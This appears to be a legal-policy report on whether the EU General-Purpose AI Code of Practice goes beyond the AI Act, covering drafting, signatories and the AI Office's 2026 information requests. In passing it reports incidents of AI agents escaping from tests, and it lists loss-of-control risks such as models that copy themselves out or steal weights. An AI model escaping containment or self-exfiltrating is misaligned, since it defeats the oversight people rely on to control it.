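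Measure 8.3 has a weaker basis in the Act. Article 55 requires companies to assess and mitigate risks, and a company with an unhealthy culture could still do both well, at least for a while. The measure also lacks a clear standard, since its indicators are only examples. The lack of a standard makes the measure easy to comply with but gives the AI Office a lot of room to decide what counts as a healthy culture. Measure 8.3 adds more to the Act than the other two measures, though the practical burden is probably small.

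Vague commitments like this can become more definite over time. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how to interpret Commitment 8, concentrating on Measure 8.1, which it considers most in need of clarification. It uses the methods lawyers use to interpret legislation, looking at the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the measure. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile*. Under the second, courts prefer a reading that makes a rule effective. After comparing the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries, the report recommends priorities for companies and provides a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

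The two principles can conflict, since proportionality favours lighter requirements where the risk is small, while *effet utile* favours requirements strong enough to make a difference. Neither can supply a legal basis that the Act lacks. The report's research question is how to interpret Commitment 8, not whether Article 55 supports it.

The report's summary also describes what the code "requires" of "providers", although only signatories have agreed to follow it. This is probably shorthand, but treating a voluntary text like a statute gives some support to Ebers's prediction that the code would influence how officials understand the law.

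### Which risks must companies assess?

The code's list of systemic risks has an explicit mandate in Article 56(2)(c), and Article 55 could hardly work without some agreement on which risks companies should look for.

Under Measure 2.1, a signatory considers the five broad types of risk in the Act's definition, from public health to society as a whole. It then decides which risks of these types its model presents and whether they are systemic. Whatever it decides, it must also assess four specified risks. Three of them closely match examples of systemic risk in recital 110 of the Act.

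| Specified risk | What it covers | Closest examples in recital 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making attacks or accidents much easier or more harmful | The same four categories, including lower barriers to weapons development |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Unintended problems of control, and models that copy themselves |
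| Cyber offence | Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks | Offensive cyber capabilities |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers | Disinformation, and harm to democratic processes |

The AI Office at one point doubted that the list belonged in the code, and suggested in a note in the second draft that its own guidelines might be a better place for the topic. But the Commission's July 2025 guidelines dealt with other questions, and the list stayed in the code. Critics would have gained little from moving it, because guidelines give the Commission's view of what the law means for every provider, including Meta, while the code's list commits only signatories.

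"Harmful manipulation" fits the Act least well. The Disruptive Competition Project argued that companies could not reasonably assess it from the model alone unless the code linked it to manipulation specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. It presented this as a complaint about unclear drafting, but the complaint also has a legal basis, because Article 3(65) limits systemic risks to those specific to the most advanced capabilities, and people can produce propaganda with a weak model or without one.

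The final text largely meets this objection. It refers to "significantly enhancing" the capacity for persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, particularly in conversations with several exchanges. How much a model enhances this capacity plausibly depends on how advanced it is. When in doubt, signatories are to interpret the list in light of the Act's definition.

CCIA also complained that developers cannot know how other companies will build a model into their products. This affects the risk of manipulation, because a model that is harmless in a spreadsheet may be persuasive in a companion app. Under recital (b) of the safety chapter, signatories are to take account of such products only "as reasonably foreseeable", so they do not have to predict every use.

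Measure 4.1 creates a more serious difficulty. For each risk, signatories normally define measurable levels based on what a model can do, and use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. They may use other criteria for a risk that such levels don't suit, unless it is one of the four specified risks. This is workable for cyber offence, because testers can observe which attacks a model completes. It is much harder for manipulation, because testers can learn little about a chatbot's effect on an election from an experiment in which it changes volunteers' minds. The drafters had a mandate to list manipulation, but by prescribing one way of judging it, they left signatories less freedom than Article 55(1)(b) does. This is mild overreach on the test's third question.

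Other critics complained that the list is narrower than the Act. The Act's definition covers fundamental rights, but none of the four specified risks deals directly with discrimination or privacy. Signatories must still consider such risks under Measure 2.1, although each company decides whether they are systemic.

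## How the drafters and the Commission answered

The chairs answered the charge of overreach mainly in the notes at the front of each draft and through changes between drafts. They could say little else in public because each had signed a confidentiality declaration, which bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until 10 July 2030, five years after the code came out, unless the AI Office agrees in writing. Outsiders therefore often have to guess why the chairs made a particular change.

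Alexander Peukert, who co-chaired the work on copyright, has since described the process in an academic article, drawing on public documents and his own experience.

### The chairs' notes

In the second and third drafts, the chairs wrote that the provisions of the AI Act had "principally" guided them. They also named other influences, including research on AI governance, international approaches and industry best practice. Considering international approaches has a basis in the Act, since Article 56(1) calls for it. Industry best practice can help explain what "state of the art" means in Article 55, but a practice doesn't become a legal duty just because leading companies follow it.

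In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs admitted that the references to the Act were not yet exhaustive and said they expected to complete them later. The European Commission gave a more favourable account, describing an attempt to show clearly which obligations came from the Act. Both statements can be true, but a company checking a measure that winter sometimes had to find the matching duty in the Act on its own.

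By March 2025 the links to the Act were clearer. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had four objectives, three of which cite specific duties: Article 53(1)(a) and (b) for documentation, Article 53(1)(c) and (d) for copyright and training data, and Article 55(1) for systemic risk. The commitments on documentation and copyright also open by naming the obligation they are meant to fulfil, but the first five safety commitments do not. In the final safety chapter, the drafters cited a legal text for every commitment. This partly answered the critics, but a citation only shows which duty the drafters had in mind, and a critic can still argue that the measure has little to do with that duty.

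The remaining, broader objective is to help companies comply and to help the AI Office check that they do. This could include giving the Office "sufficient visibility into trends" in how companies develop, release and use models, but none of the eight duties in Articles 53 and 55 is about industry trends. The later commitment to tell the AI Office about development plans doesn't match any of those duties either.

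The chairs also published seven drafting principles, which they kept almost unchanged between the two drafts. One was that measures should be proportionate, meaning suitable and necessary for their purpose and not excessively burdensome. Another was that the code should recognise less burdensome methods if a company could show that they were at least as safe. These principles closely match two of this report's three tests for individual measures, whether a measure is reasonable and whether it allows alternatives. The chairs therefore accepted the standard, though they did not always write it into the measures, for example those on outside evaluations.

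The sixth principle is some evidence for the critics' view. The chairs wrote that many commitments were intended to support cooperation, for example by having developers share safety infrastructure and best practices. They cited Article 56 and two recitals as authority, but not Article 53 or Article 55. Providers had objected to one such measure, the compulsory sharing of risk-assessment tools. The chairs' own explanation suggests that they were pursuing an aim outside the eight duties.

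In the third draft's preamble, signatories recognise that a gap in the code does not release them from the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The chairs evidently thought the Act could require more than the code in places. They also had signatories acknowledge that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The final version kept that statement, and Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) concludes from it that the code offers no legal certainty.

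### Key performance indicators

The chairs' largest general concession was on key performance indicators, which are used to assess measures and which Article 56(4) expressly allows "as appropriate". In the first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, the chairs said they were still considering specific indicators.

The second draft introduced indicators, and the code grew from 36 pages to 66. CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, an analysis by a Washington think tank, describes specific indicators for each measure, but the chairs called the indicators preliminary and said that some were missing for lack of time. They strongly encouraged feedback and expected the final code to contain more detailed indicators.

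According to their notes, a company that found a certain dangerous capability in its model would put certain safeguards in place, and the indicators would track those safeguards. A measure against a severe risk might have several indicators, so that a company would have to either act on the risk or show robustly that the harm was extremely unlikely.

The feedback was largely hostile, at least from providers. In their joint *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, they asked the drafters to:

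- remove KPI 2.4.1, which they said required proof of copyright compliance in advance;
- change KPI 15.1 so that companies would assess their adherence to their own safety frameworks once a year instead of every six months;
- delete KPIs 15.4 and 15.5 entirely;
- give companies more freedom than Commitment 14 and its indicators allowed in assigning responsibility for risk.

The unsigned *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which Google filed, added that the indicators "set perverse incentives" and would distract companies from real safety work.

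The chairs removed every indicator from the third draft. They wrote that they had instead "sharpened the reporting Commitments" and told readers not to expect indicators in the final code. They did not explain the decision in their opening notes.

The Act names indicators, so a code may clearly contain some, and this was not an admission that they had been unlawful. The words "as appropriate" let the drafters judge whether indicators are useful, and there were practical reasons to think that they weren't. Researchers were still working out how to measure the safety of a model, and a company that has to meet a number may improve the number without improving anything else, which was the kind of problem raised in the complaint about perverse incentives. The drafters also needed companies to sign the code.

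A particular indicator could still have exceeded the Act. Article 56(4) allows a code to measure whether signatories keep their commitments, but measuring a commitment doesn't give it a legal basis if it has none in Articles 53 or 55. KPI 2.4.1 might have exceeded the Act for that reason, whereas the dispute over KPI 15.1 was about frequency. Each deleted indicator and measure would need its own check, because the deleted measure on third-party datasets, for example, probably had an adequate basis in the Act.

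The day after the third draft came out, Euronews (2025) reported that lobby groups were still worried despite the concession, and Boniface de Champris of CCIA said serious problems remained. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI*, the drafters cut more detail from the final text about what companies should put in their safety frameworks and relied more on general principles, which left the text unclear. Companies got the less prescriptive text they had asked for, but vaguer commitments also give the AI Office more room to interpret them.

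### Peukert's account

European standards bodies work by consensus, and companies or their associations usually write the codes of conduct under the EU's data protection law. By contrast, Peukert writes that the chairs of the AI code were in principle free to adopt rules that some or even most stakeholders rejected, and that they did so. He knows of no other non-legislative EU text whose drafting the institutions handed to independent experts in a similar way.

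This helps explain why companies felt that the drafters had ignored them. Nobody voted on the text, and companies could not block a measure even if the whole industry objected. But a measure that most participants dislike may still specify a duty well, and a code based on consensus among companies could just as easily have fallen short of the Act.

Most of the chairs came from computer science or AI governance, and only the two who wrote the copyright rules were lawyers. The AI Office gave them legal advice, sometimes together with the Commission's copyright unit, so they did not have to work out the limits of the Act alone. The Office also chose the chairs, designed the process and worked with them throughout to keep the text consistent. If a measure went too far, the Office had probably seen it and allowed it. Peukert adds that the Commission did not always embrace what the chairs wrote,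 so it would be wrong to treat them as its ghostwriters.

Providers had better access to the chairs than anyone else. They attended dedicated workshops, while according to Peukert the live exchanges with everyone else took place in four plenary sessions where few people could speak. The Commission describes more opportunities to take part. Its page on the second draft mentions working group meetings with spoken feedback, questions and polls, and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) says the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the models.

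Tech Policy Press criticised the Commission for giving privileged access to a few leading American companies that wanted a weaker code. Peukert considers this access justified because Article 56(3) gives providers a larger role than other participants, and providers have to carry out the duties and know the technology best. Either way, the companies that alleged overreach had more opportunity than other participants to argue their case before the text was final.

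Peukert also writes that the text of 10 July 2025 already reflected the positions and red lines of all the key actors, by which he means the chairs, the providers, the Commission and the AI Board. He reasons that otherwise the companies could not have signed it and the Commission and the Board could not have approved it within three weeks. This is consistent with his remark about rules that most stakeholders rejected, since most of the roughly one thousand participants were not among these key actors.

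His inference from the timing is reasonable, but "all" is too strong, because Meta refused to sign and xAI accepted only one chapter. Some direct evidence also supports the inference. In their joint paper, the providers had called it a "red line" to give outside evaluators non-restrictive access or access to a model's inner workings, and the word "non-restrictive" was gone by July. None of this shows whether the remaining measures are within the Act. A company may sign a code that requires more than the law does because the extra work costs little or because it wants good relations with the regulator.

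Peukert helped to write the text and has an interest in defending it, so his criticisms are more valuable. He thinks haste can produce poor law and that the process left accountability unclear, because no single party controlled the drafting, signing and approval.

### Were Parliament and the member states shut out?

Besides his argument about the Commission's powers, Ebers claimed on Verfassungsblog that the drafters worked without input from the European Parliament or oversight from the member states. The claim about Parliament is wrong. The chairs presented their work to a joint working group of two parliamentary committees on 11 December 2024, and Peukert says they consulted Parliament on every version.

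Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told colleagues the next day that certain measures needed to be clarified and strengthened, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice*. In February 2025 he still had "serious concerns" about the transparency of training data, as Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align* reported. Parliament could not block the code because Article 56 gives it no formal role.

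Ebers was closer to the truth about the member states, which had access to the process but hardly the oversight he wanted. The chairs met national experts from all 27 countries on 27 November 2024 and the AI Board on 10 December. But Peukert describes the Board's role as largely advisory, or even that of an observer, partly because its steering group on general-purpose AI started work only after the drafting had begun. National authorities had no influence, probably because none was yet operating. Peukert thinks the member states couldn't keep up.

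The legislators who spoke up accused the draft code of narrowing the Act, the opposite of Meta's complaint. In March 2025, eight politicians who had negotiated the Act wrote to Commissioner Virkkunen. They included Carme Artigas, who had represented the Council, and members of Parliament from the centre-right to the Greens. Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues, 2025) objected that the draft made it voluntary to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They wrote that this had never been the intention of the final negotiations, and that it was "dangerous, undemocratic" to reinterpret and narrow the law through a code. They asked her to reject the code if necessary.

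Like Ebers, the negotiators based their legal argument on the limits on the Commission's powers, though they were attacking an omission and Ebers was attacking additions to the Act. They cited a Court of Justice ruling (C-355/10) under which only the legislature may adopt the essential rules on a subject, so that others cannot rewrite them later.

The negotiators argued that a model's capabilities or reach determine whether its provider belongs to the systemic-risk group, and that a provider in that group must assess every systemic risk, including risks to fundamental rights, without any further test of severity. They called the Act "crystal clear" on this, which is too confident. Article 3(65) lists fundamental rights, but it also defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, so capabilities help determine which risks are systemic as well as which models are covered.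 The final code partly reflects the negotiators' position, since signatories must at least consider risks to fundamental rights.

The letter is rare testimony from participants about what the negotiators intended. It should still carry limited weight, since politicians can remember a compromise in ways that suit them, and courts rely mainly on the text the legislature adopted. The letter also doesn't mention outside evaluators, so it can't settle CCIA's claim that the negotiators had rejected them.

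### The adequacy assessments

The Commission published its opinion on the code on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply. It found that the code "adequately covers" Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a summary on a digital policy website. The Commission noted that the code lacked formal performance indicators but considered the reporting commitments adequate for the time being. It also stressed that joining the code does not replace other duties under EU law, particularly in copyright.

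The Commission compared the code's twelve commitments with the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) lists documentation, cybersecurity and the reporting of serious incidents among the points it checked. The Commission concluded that the code met the adequacy requirements of Article 56(6) and contributed to the proper application of the Act. The AI Board was to assess the code separately, and the Commission states that both bodies confirmed it as an adequate voluntary tool.

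Meta's accusation and the Commission's finding that the code covers the Act's duties could both be correct, because a code with extra measures would still cover those duties. The Commission also found that the code was aligned with the legal framework, which suggests that it saw no obvious excess. But neither summary mentions a search for measures that go beyond the duties, and Article 56(6) did not require one.

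Even on coverage, the Commission does not seem to have been very strict, since it accepted a documentation form with no entry for the test results that Article 53(1)(a) requires.

The Commission was also judging a text that its own AI Office had helped to shape. In April, Ebers had warned the Commission and the Board not to "simply rubber-stamp" the draft. Peukert, who defends the outcome, also describes what they eventually did as rubber-stamping. In his view, the real bargaining had ended before 10 July, which would explain how they could finish in three weeks. It also means the assessment adds little independent evidence about where the Act's limits lie.

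### The Commission's reply and Parliament's

In its questions and answers on the code, the European Commission rejects the charge that the code imposes obligations beyond the Act. It says the code imposes no obligations at all and does not exceed the Act's scope. According to the Commission, the code helps companies meet existing duties "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens".

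This answer covers Meta's accusation without mentioning Meta. The Commission probably wrote it before Joel Kaplan announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign, because the same page still describes the guidelines published that day as forthcoming. The wording was still there after an update in July 2026.

The Commission is right that a voluntary code cannot create a legal obligation, but its other statements are too sweeping. A signatory has to look for outside evaluators for its most capable new models and act on complaints from rightsholders, and a company that complies in another way may not have to do either. Signing may still mean less work overall, since the company doesn't have to design and justify its own compliance programme, but that doesn't answer Kaplan, whose complaint was about the code's scope. The safety chairs were more careful when they called their chapter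 "a way of complying", which leaves open that there may be easier ways.

In its press release, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the Commission wrote that it had "received" the code from 13 independent experts. The experts did write it, but the wording makes the Commission sound more distant from the drafting than it was. It also illustrates Peukert's point about accountability. If someone complains about a measure, the Commission can cite the experts' independence, and the experts can cite the Commission's legal advice.

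The members of Parliament who followed the drafting most closely eventually accepted the code. In April 2025, Benifei still worried that the Commission was making developers' obligations lighter than those in the Act (Szczepanski, 2025, *Brando Benifei believes that the Commission is not respecting the legislator's wishes*). On 16 July, he and Michael McNamara, the co-chairs of Parliament's working group on the Act, called the final text a "compromise that retains core protections" despite intense lobbying, time pressure and geopolitical tensions (MLex, 2025, *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice*).

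They saw the code as a balance between industry's concerns and civil society's demands, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025). They urged every provider to sign and implement it in full, and asked the Commission and the member states to resist attempts to dilute it. Like the adequacy assessments, their statement addressed whether the code kept enough of the Act's protections. Benifei had argued for months that the drafts did too little, so he unsurprisingly did not take up the complaint that they did too much.

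## What signing and refusing the code mean in practice

In July 2025, CCIA Europe said the final text of the code would leave signatories worse off than other companies. This was a prediction, because the duties did not yet apply to anyone. The Commission replied that signing means less work, and defenders of the code added that it binds only companies that sign. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to act against both signatories and non-signatories, so there is now a little evidence to compare with these claims.

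### Who has signed

Twenty-six companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In early September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The others are Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Dweve, AI Studio Delta and Open Hippo.

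The Commission does not explain why the number fell. Signatories can withdraw at any time, but they appear on the public list only if they agree to, so a missing name doesn't prove that a company has withdrawn. The large developers that signed in 2025 are all still on the list.

xAI appears separately because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Article 56(7) provides only for the reverse, signing just the part on Article 53, but the Commission accepted xAI's choice. A company that leaves out a chapter loses the benefit of the code for the duties in that chapter, so xAI has to show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. If the AI Office ever insisted that xAI handle rightsholders' complaints as the Copyright chapter describes, it would be enforcing a text that xAI had expressly declined.

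Meta is not on the list, and nothing suggests it has changed its mind about this code. It did sign the separate code on labelling AI-generated content in the summer of 2026. De Biase (2026), in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, concludes that Meta has evidently come to see the European approach as intelligent. One signature is weak evidence for that, since Meta may have found the labelling code cheaper to comply with than the general-purpose code. But the signature suggests that Meta doesn't object to EU codes in principle, so it more likely objects to the contents of the general-purpose code.

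Refusing the code has not kept Meta's products out of Europe either. According to a Cyprus News Agency report, *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν* (Κωστάκη, 2026), the Commission confirmed on 30 November 2026 that Meta had told it about the upcoming EU release of its AI agent, Muse.

Meta gets most of the attention, but other well-known developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, are also missing from the list of signatories.

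### How the AI Office treats the two groups

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat companies that sign the code differently from those that don't. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the Commission will focus on checking whether signatories follow the code. Other companies must show how they comply with the Act and report their measures to the AI Office. This table adds details from the European Commission's questions and answers on signing.

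| Step | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing measures | Follows the code | Designs its own |
| Explaining them | Supplies the documents and reports that the code asks for | Reports its measures and explains why they are enough, for instance by comparing them with the code |
| Routine supervision | The AI Office mainly checks adherence to the code | The AI Office may ask for information, and for access to models, more often |
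| First year, to August 2026 | The AI Office assumed good faith if some measures were not yet in place | No such promise |
| Fines | Commitments under the code can count in the company's favour | Same maximum, without that credit |
| Changing course | May withdraw at any time | May sign at any time |

The Commission says it asks non-signatories more questions because it knows less about how they comply. This is plausible, since the code requires signatories to document a great deal. But if a non-signatory sends the AI Office a thorough account of its measures, the Office knows about as much as it would about a signatory, and the justification for extra requests largely disappears.

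The good-faith promise mattered less than it sounds, because the AI Office could not fine anyone during that year. The Commission also worded the promise in two ways, and a cautious lawyer would have relied on the weaker one. On one page, the Commission said it would "not necessarily" treat incomplete implementation at the start as a broken commitment. In its general questions and answers, it said it would not do so at all and would not reproach the company for violating the Act.

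Signing the code also does not commit a company to later versions. The AI Office will review the text at least every two years and invite signatories to sign each new version.

Signatories also have some influence over how the current version is interpreted. They have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. If the Taskforce agrees on how to interpret a vague measure, such as the one on a "healthy risk culture", that interpretation could affect how officials judge every company, including those that took no part in the discussion.

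### Which group has more to do?

CCIA counted the measures a company has to carry out, while the Commission was mostly thinking of the work needed to prove compliance.

A developer that has signed the code and has a new model clearly more capable than its predecessors must look for outside evaluators, even if its own team is excellent. A developer that has not signed can test the model in-house, but it has to persuade the AI Office that its evaluation meets the standard in Article 55. If the Office compared the evaluation with the code, it would immediately see that no outside evaluators took part, and it might ask for access to the model to check the results. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch AI policy organisation ALLAI, lists independent evaluations among the ways non-signatories may have to prove compliance. If that happens, a company that refused the code partly to avoid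 outside evaluators could still have to hire them.

Complaints from rightsholders are a better example for CCIA, because here signing the code does add work. A signatory has to act on the complaints, while a non-signatory could write in its comparison that it has no such procedure because Article 53(1)(c) does not require one. The AI Office would have trouble finding wording in the Act to contradict that.

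CCIA is right that signing can bring extra measures, and the Commission is probably right that signing is less work overall for most companies. A small developer gets a ready-made form and a list of steps that it would otherwise have to pay lawyers to draw up. Meta can afford to design its own compliance programme, and the freedom to leave out measures it dislikes may well be worth the cost.

Legal certainty is harder to compare, and neither signatories nor non-signatories have much of it. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and nobody outside the Commission knows what it will accept as an adequate alternative. Kaplan gave legal uncertainty as one of his reasons for refusing the code, but lawyers at William Fry saw it as a problem for companies that don't sign, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*.

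### Fines for breaking the Act, not the code

Signatories might also be worse off because their lapses are easier to identify. A signatory promises to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, so reporting it after eight clearly breaks that commitment. A company that never signed only has to report the breach "without undue delay" under the Act, and only if it counts as a serious incident.

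But breaking a commitment in the code is not in itself grounds for a fine. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, fails to answer a request for information or answers it misleadingly, refuses access to a model, or fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested. The signatory that took eight days to report a serious incident would have to argue that this was not an undue delay, and so would a non-signatory that took as long. Both would be making that argument to officials who know the code.

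This is good evidence for the reply that the code doesn't bind anyone who hasn't signed it. Signatories can't be fined for breaking the code either, but signing may reduce a fine they receive under the AI Act.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The power to impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026. The 3% figure applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could face a fine of up to €3 billion, and even a modest discount on that would pay for a lot of compliance work.

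The AI Office's other powers are the same for signatories and non-signatories. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and require corrective measures, according to another law firm's summary, WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the Office's first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where these are not enough. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, sounded less patient on 11 September, after the incidents in which AI agents had escaped from tests. He told providers to get their own operations in order and mentioned model recalls as an option in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern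 mit Modell-Rückruf*. The companies he had in mind included OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both signed the code.

### The first formal requests

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information". Article 91 of the Act requires each such request to state its legal basis, its purpose, the information the Office wants and a deadline (European Commission, *Article 91*). If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a further request, and a company that ignores that one risks a fine.

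Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received information requests from the EU. The Commission did not name the companies. It treats the requests as a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

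The fullest account of the contents comes from Virkkunen's interview in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models:

- how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
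- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules.

According to Virkkunen, the Commission wrote about copyright to developers that had not published the form on their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. On security, it left out some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. Neither criterion mentions the code, which matters for CCIA's claim. Every provider must publish the training-data form, so a signatory that failed to do so could also have received a request.

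Signing may still have helped indirectly. The AI Office had offered close collaboration during the first year, particularly to signatories, so they were more likely to be among the providers it already knew well. But Virkkunen did not say that those providers were signatories, and a company that refused the code can still talk to the Office.

Non-signatories almost certainly received requests. Only 21 companies on the public list had signed the Copyright chapter, so if more than 30 received questions about copyright, at least ten of them had not signed it, unless a good number of signatories chose to stay off the list. It is not known whether Meta received one. Euractiv asked Meta and four signatories, but none replied immediately.

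Borak includes Meta's models among those involved in the hacking incidents that preceded the requests, but the press reports on the Commission's later questions about such incidents name only OpenAI and Anthropic. So the two companies closest to a formal investigation are both signatories. This is poor evidence that signing attracts enforcement, because both had disclosed serious incidents and the Commission would have had to react whether they had signed or not. But it does show that signing offers little protection after a serious incident.

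### Did the AI Office use the code as its yardstick?

The requests are not public, so the evidence is indirect. On the day Meta refused to sign, MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) reported that the Commission regarded the voluntary code as the benchmark for showing compliance. The questions a year later are consistent with that. Concern about an AI stealing a model resembles the code's requirement to isolate models so they cannot copy themselves out. The question about outside evaluators is stronger evidence because the code requires them before and after release, while Article 55 does not mention them.

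The Act could also have prompted that question. Annex XI asks companies to describe internal or external adversarial testing, and officials who want to know how a company evaluates its models would naturally ask who does the testing. A company may answer that it tests only in-house and explain why that is enough. The question becomes a demand for external testing only if the AI Office rejects such an answer solely because no outsiders took part, and no such case has become public.

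Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Under the Act, a non-signatory has to comply with Articles 53 and 55, not with the chapters of a code it rejected. If the AI Office interprets the alternative as Mätzler describes, every measure in the code applies to everyone, and companies can choose only how to prove compliance. Meta would then have a strong complaint about enforcement, regardless of the code's text.

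This one phrase is weak evidence, though, because it is Mätzler's wording, not the Office's. It is also imprecise, since only providers of systemic-risk models need the safety chapter. Mätzler reports that those providers received additional questions about Article 55, so at least that part of the requests followed the structure of the Act.

The code's influence on non-signatories probably varies by subject. It is strong on security, where the Act says only that protection must be "adequate". It should be weak on complaints from rightsholders, because a company can point out that the Act doesn't require companies to handle them. Outside evaluation falls somewhere in between, and a decision by the AI Office would be most informative there.

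A measure from the code could become legally binding on a company that never signed it. Under Article 93, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with a provider before it orders measures against a systemic risk, such as a recall of the model. If the provider offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding by decision. A company that wants to end an inquiry quickly and avoid a possible recall might well offer a measure from the code, since the Commission has already found the code adequate.

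Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* expected the first months of enforcement to shape whether companies treat the code as a serious framework or a voluntary gesture. Most large Western developers had already decided to take it seriously, at least on paper. The AI Office has yet to publicly judge a company that chose another way to comply.

There appears to be no independent account of how Meta, or any other company that rejected the code, demonstrates compliance. Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta has satisfied the Office or is in a long argument with it. The Office could learn about problems through the channels it has opened for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream companies. It is also becoming able to check companies' claims itself, with a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

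No court challenge to the code appears to have begun. Companies have had little to challenge, because by early December 2026 the Commission had issued no fine and opened no formal investigation under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI. A company has little reason to sue over a request for information that it can simply answer.
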